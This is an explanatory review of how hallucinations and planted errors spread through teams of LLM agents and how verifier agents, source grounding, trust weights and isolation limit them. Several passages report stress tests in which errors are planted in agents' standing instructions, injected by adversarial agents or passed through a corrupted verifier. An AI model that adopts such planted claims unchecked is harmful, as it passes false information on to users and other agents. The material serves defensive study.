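# Verifier agents, source grounding and memory pruning as defences against error spread among AI agents

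## How one agent's error reaches others, and where a defence can act

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. An agent is such a model run in a loop. It reads messages, may use tools such as a search engine or a calculator, and produces output that others can read. In a pipeline, each agent works from the previous agent's output. In an agent population, which may be a team of three or a simulated society of thousands, agents exchange messages or share a memory, a store of records that outlasts any one conversation. Language models also hallucinate, which means they present false or unsupported claims as facts. An agent that reads another agent's hallucination can take it as true and base its own output on it.

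Developers have tried several defences, each acting somewhere between the first error and its last reader. Verifier agents judge the claims of other agents. Grounding ties a claim to evidence outside the agents' conversation, such as a document or a tool result. Labels show where a claim came from or how far it has been confirmed. Pruning removes stored records according to a rule.

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, trace one error through four agents that write a financial report. A Researcher agent extracts a company's cost of goods sold from its filings as $71.2 billion, but the true figure is $63.1 billion. An Analyst agent, which sees only the Researcher's text, calculates an increase of 8.3% on the year before. A Writer agent reports that costs are rising and adds supply chain disruptions as the reason. A Reviewer agent, which has no access to the filings, finds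 the text internally consistent and approves it. Nobody attacks the pipeline, and every agent follows its instructions. The error becomes harder to detect at each step, because anyone can compare a raw figure with a filing, but checking a growth rate means undoing the arithmetic first.

If the team then saves the approved report in a shared memory, next year's Analyst may retrieve the 8.3% as a historical figure. Correcting the Researcher will not remove it from the memory.

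### A model of spread

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses mathematics from the study of epidemics to describe how a single false claim spreads through a network of agents. An agent counts as a carrier if its output states the claim or depends on it. The Analyst is therefore a carrier even if the figure of $71.2 billion appears nowhere in its text.

The model has two probabilities and a network. Beta (β) is the chance that one carrier's output leads a reader to adopt the claim in the next round. Delta (δ) is the chance that a carrier drops the claim from one round to the next, whether through forgetting, self-correction or an outside check. The network, A, is a table of who reads whom. Let p be the probability that an agent carries the claim now, and let p₁, p₂ and so on be the same probability for each agent it reads. One round later its own probability is

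p′ = (1 − δ) × p + (1 − p) × q

where q = 1 − (1 − βp₁)(1 − βp₂)…

The first term is the chance that the agent already had the claim and kept it. The second is the chance that it did not have the claim and picked it up from at least one of the agents it reads. If β is 0.37, an agent without the claim adopts it with probability 0.37 when it reads one agent that is certain to hold it, 0.60 when it reads two and 0.84 when it reads four.

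While carriers are still rare, the formula simplifies. Each round multiplies their number by roughly (1 − δ) + β × ρ(A), so the error grows at first if

β × ρ(A) > δ

The spectral radius of the network, written ρ(A) and read "rho of A", is the factor by which the number of possible routes for a message grows, in the long run, with each step added to the route's length. If every agent reads four others, ρ(A) is 4. If a supervisor exchanges messages with four workers who do not read one another, ρ(A) is 2. In a one-way chain, ρ(A) is 0 because every route ends at the last agent.

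In a mesh of five agents, every agent reads every other, so ρ(A) is 4. Xie and colleagues fitted a β of 0.37 and a δ of 0.025. The left side of the condition is 4 × 0.37 = 1.48, far above 0.025, and the number of carriers should initially grow about 2.5-fold per round. Even if correction raised δ to 1, its highest possible value, so that every carrier dropped the error after one round, each would still pass it to about 1.48 others first. Later correction alone therefore cannot stop early growth in this network. Adoption must also fall, with β below 0.25 even if δ is 1, and below 0.125 if δ is 0.5.

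The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what happens in larger populations. If a hundred agents all read one another, ρ(A) is 99, and β would have to drop to about 0.01 even with perfect later correction. But a thousand agents that each read only four others have a ρ(A) of 4, the same as the team of five. In the model, spread depends on how many others each agent reads, not on the total number of agents. This assumes that β stays the same when each agent reads more of the others, which an experiment with five agents cannot show.

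Xie and colleagues call their criterion "a theoretical heuristic for early analysis", and the evidence does not support a stronger claim. They fitted the β of 0.37 using a meaningless random codeword, so it measures how readily agents copy a string, not how readily they accept a falsehood. The fit also has two adjustable parameters and only four points on a curve, averaged over 20 trials, so a close match is not surprising. When they fitted the model to logs from their own attack experiments, β was 0.36 and 0.27 for two meshes of four agents. Since ρ(A) is 3 in these meshes, βρ(A) is 1.09 and 0.81. In the second mesh, a δ above 0.81 would in theory be enough to stop the spread, but the fitted δ was 0.01.

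The growth condition has a more basic limit in the one-way chain, where ρ(A) is 0 and the condition never predicts growth, whatever β is. Yet 92% of the agents in the chain carried the codeword by the end of the codeword experiment. This is consistent with the mathematics, because an error can spread through a pipeline without multiplying, as long as it gets through each handoff once. The financial report came from this kind of chain. The growth condition is of little use for pipelines, and the number to watch is β at each handoff.

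### What each defence changes

The model is still useful for classifying the defences. A handoff check, made after one agent sends a message and before the next reads it, lowers β by stopping the $71.2 billion figure before the Analyst can compute anything from it. Labelling the figure as unconfirmed also lowers β, provided the Analyst gives less weight to figures labelled this way. A verifier agent that reviews claims already in circulation raises δ. Pruning also raises δ, because an agent that has dropped a claim cannot pick it up again from a deleted record. Grounding has no separate parameter in the model, but it determines how good a check is, and thus how far the check can move β or δ.

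Xie and colleagues' defence, which tracks the origin of every claim, mainly lowered β, from 0.26 to 0.05 in a mesh of four agents. The growth condition still held, because 3 × 0.05 is more than the fitted δ of zero, but the share of carriers at the end fell from 76% to 17%. In a job of only a few rounds, slowing the spread may work as well as stopping it.

Without a defence, δ depends largely on agents noticing their own mistakes, but *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct errors in their own output even though they correct the same kind of error when it comes from outside. It measured this blind spot at 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both are 2025-era models and newer ones may do better, but the result suggests that a separate checker would work better than telling an agent to recheck its own work.

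Silencing an agent changes A itself. Removing one agent from the mesh of five lowers ρ(A) from 4 to 3. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) tested a defence for six agents that switches off any agent whose rate of false claims passes a threshold. The strictest threshold left the fewest false claims and switched off 1.92 agents on average, but accuracy was 0.841. A looser threshold switched off 1.21 agents on average, and accuracy was 0.867. Silencing an agent that makes mistakes also removes its correct work.

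### Teams without a defence

Xie and colleagues also measured how far an error spreads without a defence. They tested six software frameworks for building teams of agents, with three or four agents per team. LangChain and MetaGPT arrange agents in a chain, LangGraph and CrewAI around a supervisor, and AutoGen and CAMEL in a mesh. They planted one error, an outdated notice that a data source had moved, in one agent's standing instructions and counted how many agents carried it after each message. In five of the six frameworks, every agent carried the error by the end of every run. In LangChain, an average of 89.2% did, with wide variation between runs. The error spread step by step in the chains, rose sharply in the supervised teams as soon as the supervisor adopted it, and reached every agent in the meshes within three messages. Some of the teams that reached 100% included a reviewer or quality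 tester.

In supervised teams, an error spread much further when it started with the supervisor than when it started with a worker. In LangGraph, an error planted with the supervisor reached every agent, while one planted with a worker reached 9.7% of agents. The figures for CrewAI were 100% and 15.9%. A supervisor is a hub, an agent through which most messages pass. ρ(A) alone does not show this danger, because its value is the same wherever the error starts.

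These figures are probably close to a worst case, because agents are built to obey their standing instructions, and an error placed there carries more authority than one in an ordinary message. When Xie and colleagues put a plain false claim in an ordinary message, it almost never reached the final output. The main exception was MetaGPT on multi-step mathematics, where the claim reached the output in 46.7% of runs. Disguised claims reached the output far more often than plain ones.

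Errors do not always build up along a chain, however. In the main runs of *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), which had no planted errors, chains of two and three agents answered questions on ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire, with 250 runs for each length. Every agent saw the original question and all earlier answers, and wrote a new answer. A score from 0 to 1 measured how much of each answer was false or unsupported. It fell from 0.413 to 0.345 in chains of two and from 0.422 to 0.272 in chains of three. Factual accuracy also fell, though only from 0.789 to 0.769 in the longer chains. Of the claims that the researchers traced from one agent to the next, the next agent corrected 35.2%, softened 19.4%, kept 21.3% as errors, made 7.3% worse and introduced errors into 3.8% that had been true. It dropped another 11.4%, so part of the improvement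 came from leaving claims out.

A larger problem is that the score may have fallen because a more careful model came last, and not because the chain was longer. The average for GPT-5.3, one of the three models, equals the average for the first position in the chain to the last digit, and the average for LLaMA-3-70B equals that for the third position. It looks as if GPT-5.3 always went first and LLaMA always third. A further test with the same three models in all six orders also suggests that order matters. The final score was 0.263 or 0.271 with LLaMA last, and 0.326 or 0.338 with GPT-5.3 last. Jamshidi and colleagues conclude that rewriting by a later model can bring errors back in. They also announce chains of five and seven agents, and runs with planted errors, but report no results for them.

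The two studies conflict less than they first seem to. A model can use its training to correct another agent's mistake about how photosynthesis works, but it can't use its training to check whether a data source moved last week or what a company's filing contains. Whether an error spreads probably depends more on whether later agents have independent grounds to doubt it than on how many of them there are.

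### Honest errors, planted errors and how to count them

An error can be honest, arising in the normal working of a model or program, or planted by an experimenter or attacker. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) records honest errors from an agent system in daily use. In one case, a weekly review job got no answer from its language model, so a fallback filter output leftover headings as the review, and the job recorded in its status file that a model had written them. The study also describes a pattern in which leftover output from a failed job ends up where a later model expects data, and that model writes a fluent summary of it.

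Researchers plant errors because natural ones are irregular and nobody has marked where they are. Singh and Pawar had a script shift dollar amounts by 15 to 40% directly after the Researcher's step, which gave them 346 errors with known positions. However, *Mycelium* (2026), a study of tests for hallucination detectors, warns that performance on planted errors may not carry over to natural ones. *CORRECT* (2025) modelled its planted errors on real failures of agent teams and asked people to tell the two apart. They took 47.1% of the planted errors for natural ones and recognised only 42.3% of the natural ones, no better than guessing. Carefully planted errors can evidently look natural, but this result doesn't show whether they also spread like natural errors.

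Jamshidi's experiment with six agents suggests that honest errors do not grow as planted ones do. Over five rounds, the level of false claims changed by a factor of 0.94 in clean runs. It grew by a factor of 1.12 when one agent injected false claims, 1.28 when two did, and 1.45 when the verifier itself was corrupt. Another table in the same paper gives 1.00 for the clean runs, so the safer conclusion is that honest errors held roughly steady, not that they faded. The survival rate of planted errors is therefore better evidence for comparing two defences than for predicting how many honest errors a team will let through.

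The experiments on defences use a handful of outcome measures, and each has a blind side.

| Measure | What it counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Survival rate | Share of planted errors still present in the final output | Correct content that disappeared along with the errors |
| Coverage | Share of agents that carry the error at a given moment | Whether a carrier is a hub or a bystander |
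| Adoption rate | How often an agent that disagreed with a source gives the source's answer one turn later | Agents that never disagreed |
| Amplification factor | Level of false claims at the end divided by the level at the start | How high the level was to begin with |
| False alarm rate | Share of correct claims that a verifier rejects | Errors that the verifier lets through |
| Safe completion | Share of tasks with a usable final output free of the planted error | Other errors in the same output |

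Papers use different denominators for their rates. Singh and Pawar count false alarms as a share of their checker's interventions, which differs from the share of correct claims that it rejects. Safe completion is measured to detect a defence that prevents errors by stopping the work.

The comparison group matters as much as the measure. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) had three agents debate a question after one, two or all three had read a false passage. They compared each debate with a majority vote among three copies of the same model, the same number of which had read the passage, that answered without talking to one another. Teams with one misinformed agent did fairly well because the other two outnumbered it, and debate was never significantly better than the vote without discussion. On moral questions it was worse,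 by 7 to 12 percentage points when the debaters settled the matter by voting. Debate did help in many cases where two or three agents had read the passage, by up to 24 points under voting.

In the same experiment, agents adopted the false answer no more readily than any other dissenter's answer, but the misinformed agent dissented more often. Other agents adopted its answer in 24 to 62% of cases when it spoke last, and in at most 17% when it spoke first.

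## Agents that check other agents

A verifier agent receives a message, splits it into claims, judges each one and returns a verdict. The author or the verifier then revises the text. Any of these steps can fail. In the financial report, the Writer's statement that costs rose by 8.3% because of supply chain disruptions contains three claims, about the direction of the change, its size and its cause. None of them holds. If the previous year's figure was right, costs fell by about 4%. A verifier that judges the statement as a whole may check the arithmetic, find it correct and overlook the rest. If it rejects the growth rate, the Writer still cannot work out the right one, because it has only the earlier agents' text. It can delete the claim, soften it or replace it with another wrong number.

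A verifier also needs more than two possible verdicts. Jamshidi tested a six-agent system in which a program split 31,608 outputs into 85,022 claims. The verifier marked 77,293 of them as supported and 5,540 as hallucinated, and could not decide about the other 2,189. Someone has to choose whether to let the undecided claims through, which admits errors, or block them, which discards correct work.

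Developers arrange checking in four main ways. In self-review, an agent rereads its own text. This is the easiest to set up, but it adds no new knowledge, and models tend to miss their own errors. In a debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. A dedicated verifier only checks, so it has no answer of its own to defend. A critic checks and also proposes changes.

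A panel combines the verdicts of several verifiers, and its error rates depend on the rule for combining them. Suppose three verifiers each miss 20% of errors and reject 5% of correct claims, and their mistakes are independent. If a single objection stops a claim, the panel misses 0.8% of errors but rejects 14% of correct claims. If two objections are needed, it misses 10% of errors and rejects 0.7% of correct claims. Real panels improve less on a single verifier, because their members often make the same mistakes.

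### When a check raises accuracy

A check helps if it repairs more claims than it breaks. For one round of checking and revision,

change in accuracy = e × d × r − (1 − e) × f × h

Here e is the share of claims that are false before the check, d is the share of those false claims that the verifier detects, and r is the chance that revision turns a detected false claim into a correct one. The false alarm rate, f, is the share of correct claims that the verifier rejects, and h is the chance that revising one of these rejected claims makes it false.

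In a hypothetical set of 1,000 claims, 200 are false. A good verifier detects 160 of the 200 (d = 0.8), and revision repairs 112 of those (r = 0.7). It also rejects 32 of the 800 correct claims (f = 0.04), and half of these end up wrong (h = 0.5), which is 16. Accuracy rises from 80% to 89.6%. A poor verifier detects 60 errors (d = 0.3), and revision repairs 18 of them (r = 0.3). It rejects 120 correct claims (f = 0.15), and 60 of these end up wrong. Accuracy falls to 75.8%, so the team would do better without this verifier.

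The result also depends on how good the author is. A check pays off only if

e / (1 − e) > (f × h) / (d × r)

For the good verifier above, this means an error share of more than about 3.4%. If only 20 of the 1,000 claims are false, the same verifier corrects 11 of them and breaks about 20 true claims. As authors make fewer errors, a low false alarm rate becomes more important than a high detection rate. The formula counts every claim equally, but in a pipeline, a figure that later agents use in calculations deserves more protection than a remark that none of them use.

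Some systems discard a rejected answer instead of revising it, and ask the author for a new one until the verifier accepts. For these systems, *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines the verifier gain as the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the share of all the author's answers that are correct. Suppose an author is right 60% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of every 100 answers, the verifier accepts 54 right and 12 wrong ones, so 82% of accepted answers are correct, a gain of 22 points. With unlimited attempts, the system's improvement would approach this gain. When Lu and colleagues tested 144 pairs of authors and verifiers, the verifier gain predicted the actual improvement better with ten attempts than with three.

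### Most revisions can end wrong without doing harm

*Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) measured how often agents change their answers and how often the new answer is wrong. It covers 14 cohorts, each combining a model, a set of questions and a method. The method was either a five-round debate among three copies of the model or a single self-review. The paper counts any changed answer as a detection, so its detection rate is a revision rate. In debate, agents changed about 1% to 21% of answers per round, depending on the model and the difficulty of the questions. In every cohort, most revisions (53% to 94%) ended in a wrong answer.

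They conclude from this that more agents, rounds or reviews cannot raise expected accuracy unless there is a change in the share of revisions that end wrong. That does not follow, because replacing one wrong answer with another does not lower accuracy and appears on neither side of the formula. Accuracy rises when agents turn more wrong answers into right ones than right ones into wrong ones. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, 84% of GPT-4.1's revisions in debate ended wrong, yet its accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%.

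The accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, fell from 42% to 33% in debates on school mathematics. Accuracy can only fall if agents abandon correct answers, but Nilayam and colleagues report that they did so in under 2% of all revisions. Their own counts contradict that figure. The results imply 900 answers per round, so a fall of nine points means 81 fewer correct answers. The agents also corrected 27 wrong answers, so they must have abandoned about 108 correct ones, a quarter of their 426 revisions. The same arithmetic works for other cohorts.

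| Model, questions and method | Revisions | Ended right | Ended wrong | Correct answers lost (calculated) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, AIME, debate | 431 | 68 | 363 | about 22 | 36.7% to 45.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, school mathematics, debate | 426 | 27 | 399 | about 108 | 42% to 33% |
| GPT-4.1, graduate-level science, self-review | 126 | 43 | 83 | about 55 | 66.5% to 64.5% |

The calculated losses are approximate because the scoring program left out answers it could not read. This affected about 5% of the steps on AIME, so that row is the least precise. Unreadable answers could shift the estimate for Llama by fewer than 20, which still leaves it far above 2%.

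In an appendix to the study, two annotators sorted 50 cases in which an agent lost a correct answer into four groups: spontaneous self-doubt, a slip while recalculating, another agent's argument, and unclear. They agreed on 72% of the cases and mostly disagreed about whether a case was self-doubt or a slip. The paper does not report how many cases fell into each group. But Llama also lost ten points in self-review, where no other agent was involved, so other agents' arguments can't fully explain the losses.

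Most of the AIME gain, 6.7 of 8.5 points, came in the first exchange. Nilayam and colleagues think majority voting may explain it, but the final 45.19% matches 244 correct answers out of 540 individual answers, and no whole number of correct majority votes in 180 debates gives that figure. It seems more likely that agents with a wrong answer saw a peer's right one and adopted it. Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain of 5.4 points on the science questions is harder to attribute to debate. Its agents made only 54 successful corrections, enough for about three points, and the rest may come from answers that became readable after the first round.

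None of these models used extended reasoning, and newer ones will have different rates. Studies will still need to count lost correct answers separately, because readers can't judge whether a verifier is worth having from only how often it intervenes or how often an intervention ends badly.

### A late verifier and an early warning

Agents that debate often fail to correct one another. When Becker and colleagues gave some agents a false passage, debate improved on a plain vote mainly when most of the agents were misinformed. In a version with five agents, only 10 to 36% of the misinformed agents that started with a wrong answer ended with the right one. A well-informed majority mostly won by outvoting the other agents rather than convincing them.

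The researchers then added a verifier to the debates with one misinformed agent. After the discussion, it read the transcript once, listed every factual claim that the question did not support, and marked each as plausible or doubtful using only its own knowledge. The agents received this list before they gave their final answers and voted. The list changed between 2% and 25% of the final answers but never raised accuracy. On moral questions, it lowered accuracy by 7 points with Llama-3.3 and by 8 with GLM-4.7.

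Becker and colleagues blame the timing, since the verifier's list arrived after the agents had stated their solutions. The instructions suggest two further reasons. A short question supports almost no facts about the world, so correct background knowledge also ended up on the list of unsupported claims. This makes false alarms likely, although the verifier could mark such claims as plausible. The agents also received conflicting instructions: to extract their earlier solution without modifying it, and to take the verifier's list into account. The result therefore counts against this verifier more than against verifiers in general.

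The researchers got better results from a much simpler remedy, which was to add one sentence to every agent's task telling agents that any extra information might be unreliable and that they should check it against their own knowledge. When all three agents had read the false passage, this raised accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and task, by up to 18 points under voting and 28 under consensus, where the last speaker's answer counts. When the passage was true or absent, accuracy changed by between −6 and +3 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

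These large gains are not directly comparable with the verifier's result, because the verifier was tested with only one misinformed agent. With one misinformed agent, the warning added 6 to 10 points on commonsense questions, and on moral questions for one of the three models. In the other cases, the informed majority already won the vote. Even so, the warning helped in some of the cases with one misinformed agent, while the verifier helped in none. A warning adds almost no overhead and reaches agents before they commit to an answer, so it is a sensible baseline for evaluating any verifier.

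An earlier experiment also found that an instruction could help as much as a new role. In 2025, Mert Cemri and colleagues studied more than 150 failed runs of agent teams and listed weak verification as one of three broad causes. They then changed two frameworks that ran on GPT-4o, an older model. *More Robust Multi-Agent Systems* reports that AG2 solved 84.3% of mathematics tasks before the changes. Better prompts, including an instruction to complete a checklist before answering, raised this to 89%. Replacing a student and an assistant with a problem solver, a coder and a verifier raised it to 88.8%. ChatDev, a framework for writing software, went from 89.6% to 90.3% with better prompts and to 91.5% with a new structure. Each change had several parts, so the verifier's share of the gain is unknown.

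### Verification, trust and isolation together

Jamshidi combined isolation, the rule that switches off unreliable agents, with a verifier and trust weights. After each round, the verifier estimates the share of each agent's claims that are false. As that share rises, the agent's trust weight falls, so it counts for less in the final vote. Jamshidi also tested the parts separately, in teams of six agents under attack.

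| Defence | Accuracy | Share of false claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.812 | 0.118 |
| Isolation only | 0.829 | 0.104 |
| Trust weights only | 0.836 | 0.097 |
| Verification only | 0.844 | 0.089 |
| Trust weights and verification | 0.853 | 0.083 |
| All three | 0.867 | 0.072 |

Verification improved accuracy the most on its own, and the other two measures added to it. But the gain of 5.5 points applies to teams under attack. Without an attack, accuracy rose only from 0.986 to 0.991 in one table and from 0.982 to 0.984 in another, because there were few errors left to repair, as the formula would predict. Other tables in the paper also give different accuracies for the full defence, 0.867 in one and 0.860 in another. The ranking of the three measures is probably more reliable than the exact differences between them.

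All three measures rely on the same verdicts, so a bad verifier undermines the whole defence. Jamshidi tested this by randomly altering some verdicts. With 20% altered, the team's accuracy was 0.824, still higher than with no defence, but with 30% altered it fell to 0.798, which was lower than with no defence. Random errors are a fairly mild test because they don't all favour the same false claim.

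The real verifier did much better than that. On 1,000 claims, it agreed with human annotators 92.7% of the time and had a false-positive rate of 4.1%. If that rate is the share of correct claims it flagged as false, roughly four in ten flags would be on correct claims, even though the verifier detects more than 90% of errors, because only about 6.5% of claims in the whole experiment were hallucinated. Deleting every flagged claim would therefore lose a good deal of correct work, while rechecking flagged claims would lose much less.

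### Mistakes that author and verifier share

The detection rate in the formula refers to the errors that this particular author makes. A verifier may be good at spotting false claims in general and still accept the ones its author believes, because both models learned from similar text. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often this happens. Let a be the share of false claims that one model accepts, b the share that the other accepts, and c the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

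a × b + c × √(a(1 − a)) × √(b(1 − b))

Suppose the author and verifier models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors are independent, 4% of false claims get past both models. With a correlation of 0.36, 9.8% do. The verifier still rejects 80% of all false claims, but only 51% of those the author accepts. If the good verifier in the earlier example caught only 51% of the author's errors, accuracy would rise from 80% to about 85.5% instead of 89.6%.

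A common remedy is to use a verifier from a different model family. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models on five sets of true and false claims, using a simple classifier to read each model's judgement from its internal activations. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower (8.9% against 9.8%). With another type of classifier, that share was slightly higher for pairs from different families (8.9% against 8.4%). Among individual pairs, it ranged from 0.5% to 29%. The accuracy of the two models therefore seems a better guide to how often both will accept a false claim than whether they come from different families.

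Lu and colleagues found more benefit in mixing model families. In their tests with 37 models, checking across families brought the largest gains and self-checking the smallest. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or other models in their family. The two studies' results probably differ because the verifiers checked different material. In Lu and colleagues' tests, models had written the solutions, so a verifier could recognise and favour its own way of reasoning. The other study used fixed statements that neither model had written. A verifier from another family should help against a preference for familiar reasoning, but it helps less against a falsehood that most models accept as true.

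Such falsehoods appear to be common. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed more on wrong answers when they came from the same developer, and when they were more accurate. Better models may therefore share a larger proportion of their mistakes, even though they make fewer.

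Correlations are even higher in forecasting, though harder to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Part of the correlation comes from the events themselves, because two forecasters who both give an event a 60% chance will be off by the same amount whatever happens, even if 60% was a sensible forecast.

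Adding verifiers does little about shared mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.391 in a panel of nine models. The number of independent votes that such a panel is worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

where k is the number of judges. For this panel it comes to 2.18. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

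Average correlations can also understate how often every model fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 models and found that correlations between pairs understated the rate of shared failure by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3 on open-ended mathematics and programming. If all models are wrong on a question, no method of choosing among their answers can get it right. On the same graduate-level science questions, the models almost never all failed when choosing from a list, but sometimes did when writing their own answers. Agents in a pipeline mostly write their own text, so multiple-choice tests may make a panel look safer than it is.

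Stronger models also make different kinds of errors. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 author models with 15 verifiers and found that weaker authors made more surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, which verifiers easily rejected. Good performance on a weak model's mistakes therefore does not show that a verifier can catch a strong model's mistakes. Tests that plant errors with obvious contradictions would overstate a verifier's ability in the same way.

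A developer can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. One of the claims must be false, so two models that both accept both claims share at least one error. The method gives a minimum, because it misses cases where both models reject the true claim and accept the false one. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, the researchers detected between 30 and 78% of the shared errors in the models' text answers. The method can therefore show that a pair of models is unsafe, but finding no shared errors is only weak evidence that the pair is safe.

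Giving verifiers different evidence is a more promising way to keep agents from making the same errors. In Dong, Yao and Dong's *MAVERICK* (2026), three agents with different sources and criteria check whether a cited reference exists. The system releases a reference automatically only if all three agree, and passes ambiguous cases to a person. It reached a clear verdict on 93.4% of 5,094 references and accepted none of the 1,280 fabricated ones. The paper's mathematical guarantee limits the chance of accepting a fabricated reference to 24 in a million, but it assumes that the three agents err independently. With no failures in 1,280 cases, the test alone shows only that the true rate is unlikely to be above about 0.2%, roughly a hundred times the guaranteed limit.

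## Checking claims against outside sources

Grounding gives agents evidence that their model lacks, such as a company's latest filing. Developers can supply documents before an agent writes, usually through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection for passages related to the question and adds them to the model's input. A verifier can also search for evidence after the agent writes and compare each claim with it.

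In the financial pipeline, the first approach would give the Analyst the filing along with the Researcher's summary. The second, which can be combined with the first, would let the Reviewer open the filing before approving the report. Giving an agent documents in advance can prevent an error, but it doesn't show whether the agent read them correctly or added something of its own. A later check produces a verdict on each claim, but it needs a search for each one, and other agents may already have used the text by then.

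### From a sentence to a verdict

Claim-by-claim checking goes back to two systems. In 2023, Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which split biographies written by language models into short facts and calculated the share that Wikipedia supported. A year later, Wei and colleagues' SAFE replaced Wikipedia with Google Search and had a language model write the queries and judge the results. Applied to the Writer's statement that costs rose by 8.3% because of supply chain disruptions, the procedure has five steps:

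1. The verifier extracts the three claims, about the direction of the change, its size and its cause, and makes each one understandable on its own. "Costs rose" becomes "the company's cost of goods sold rose from last year to this year".
2. It turns each claim into a query that names the company, the item and the years.
3. It fetches the evidence, in this case the filings for both years.
4. It decides whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. The filings contradict the rise and its size. If they give no reason for the change, they leave the cause open.
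5. The verifier or the author acts on the verdicts, for example by replacing the rise with a fall of about 4% and deleting the cause.

A check can look successful despite a mistake in its early steps. For example, a query with the wrong year can fetch a genuine filing that seems to contradict a correct claim.

Evidence also helps agents revise, because the document that exposes an error often contains the correct figure. Grounding can therefore raise both the detection rate, d, and the chance of a successful repair, r, in the formula for the change in accuracy.

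Later systems have changed several of these steps. *GSAR* (Kamelhar, 2026) describes a check for teams of agents that investigate technical incidents. The check separates unsupported claims from those the evidence contradicts, and gives some types of evidence more weight than others. Depending on the result, the team proceeds, rewrites the text or replans the investigation. Microsoft's *VeriTrail* is for workflows in which models write several intermediate texts, whereas older methods assume there is only one output to check. VeriTrail extracts claims from the final output and traces whether the original source supports them.

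Other methods skip claim extraction. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) removes passages from the model's input and measures how much each sentence of the answer depends on them. A sentence that depends on none of the passages probably came from the model's memory. For one of its scores, *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) uses a model that estimates whether a document implies a sentence. The score for the whole answer is based on its least supported sentence, so well-supported sentences cannot make up for an unsupported one.

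### A verifier that hands over the source

Marin's *Design Loops, Not Prompts* (2026), an article in the online publication Towards Data Science, is the source of 2026 reports that source-anchored verifiers halve hallucinations in agent loops, while self-grading does not help. Marin also developed the verifier tested in the article. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 answered 120 questions from HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, under four conditions. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, graded the final answers.

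| Condition | Hallucination rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One answer from memory, no check | 40.0% | 31.7 to 48.9% |
| Self-critique, up to three iterations | 43.3% | 34.8 to 52.3% |
| Source-anchored verifier, up to three iterations | 19.2% | 13.1 to 27.1% |
| Source given before the answer | 5.8% | 2.9 to 11.6% |

The verifier uses an encoder, a small model that turns texts into points on a sphere with many dimensions, so that related texts lie close together. Marin's *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) defines the verifier's main score as the angle between the answer and the question divided by the angle between the answer and the source. A score above 1 means that the answer is closer to the source than to the question. A second score compares the direction from question to answer with the average direction for answers known to be grounded. When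 the verifier flags an answer, the program gives Claude the source and asks for a new version.

The self-critique condition never received a source, so, as Marin states, the experiment cannot show that geometry beats self-critique when both have the same document.

There is a further problem, because the experiment has no condition in which Claude receives the source for randomly chosen questions. The loop with the verifier took 1.59 iterations on average, which means that the verifier flagged between about 30% and 59% of first answers, depending on how many needed a second rewrite. Suppose it flagged 59%, and that rewriting with the source works as well as having it from the start. Giving Claude the source for a random 59% of questions would then leave

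0.41 × 40.0% + 0.59 × 5.8% = 19.8%

of answers wrong, almost exactly the rate with the verifier. If it flagged only 30%, a random choice would leave about 30% wrong, and the verifier's ability to pick out bad answers would account for about half of the improvement. The experiment shows that access to a source helps a great deal. It does not show how much the check itself adds.

In a separate test on 300 pairs of answers, the two scores combined ranked a grounded answer above a hallucinated one in about 95% of comparisons. But on a benchmark that tests whether answers are true, the method did no better than chance. Marin also reports that the improvement did not appear in an early run that used a different model and different settings.

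Giving Claude the source first worked best and needed no loop. This is the obvious first step when a team already knows which document it needs. But a real pipeline has to find the right source, which HaluEval supplies with every question.

### Ranking the evidence

Marin's verifier is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gets the same verdict. That makes it easy to inspect, but a trained encoder still decides which texts are close. Kinds of evidence differ in how much of the verdict depends on such a judgement, from most to least:

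| Evidence | What decides the verdict | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A model reads a document | The model's judgement | The model misreads the text or shares the author's mistake |
| A program matches figures exactly | Whether two numbers are equal | The figure comes from the wrong row or year |
| A computer runs code | Whether the program works | The tests do not cover the faulty case |
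| A proof checker examines a proof | Fixed rules of logic | The proved statement differs from the intended one |

Exact matching would have stopped the $71.2 billion figure in the financial pipeline, but a program would have to repeat the calculation to check the 8.3%.

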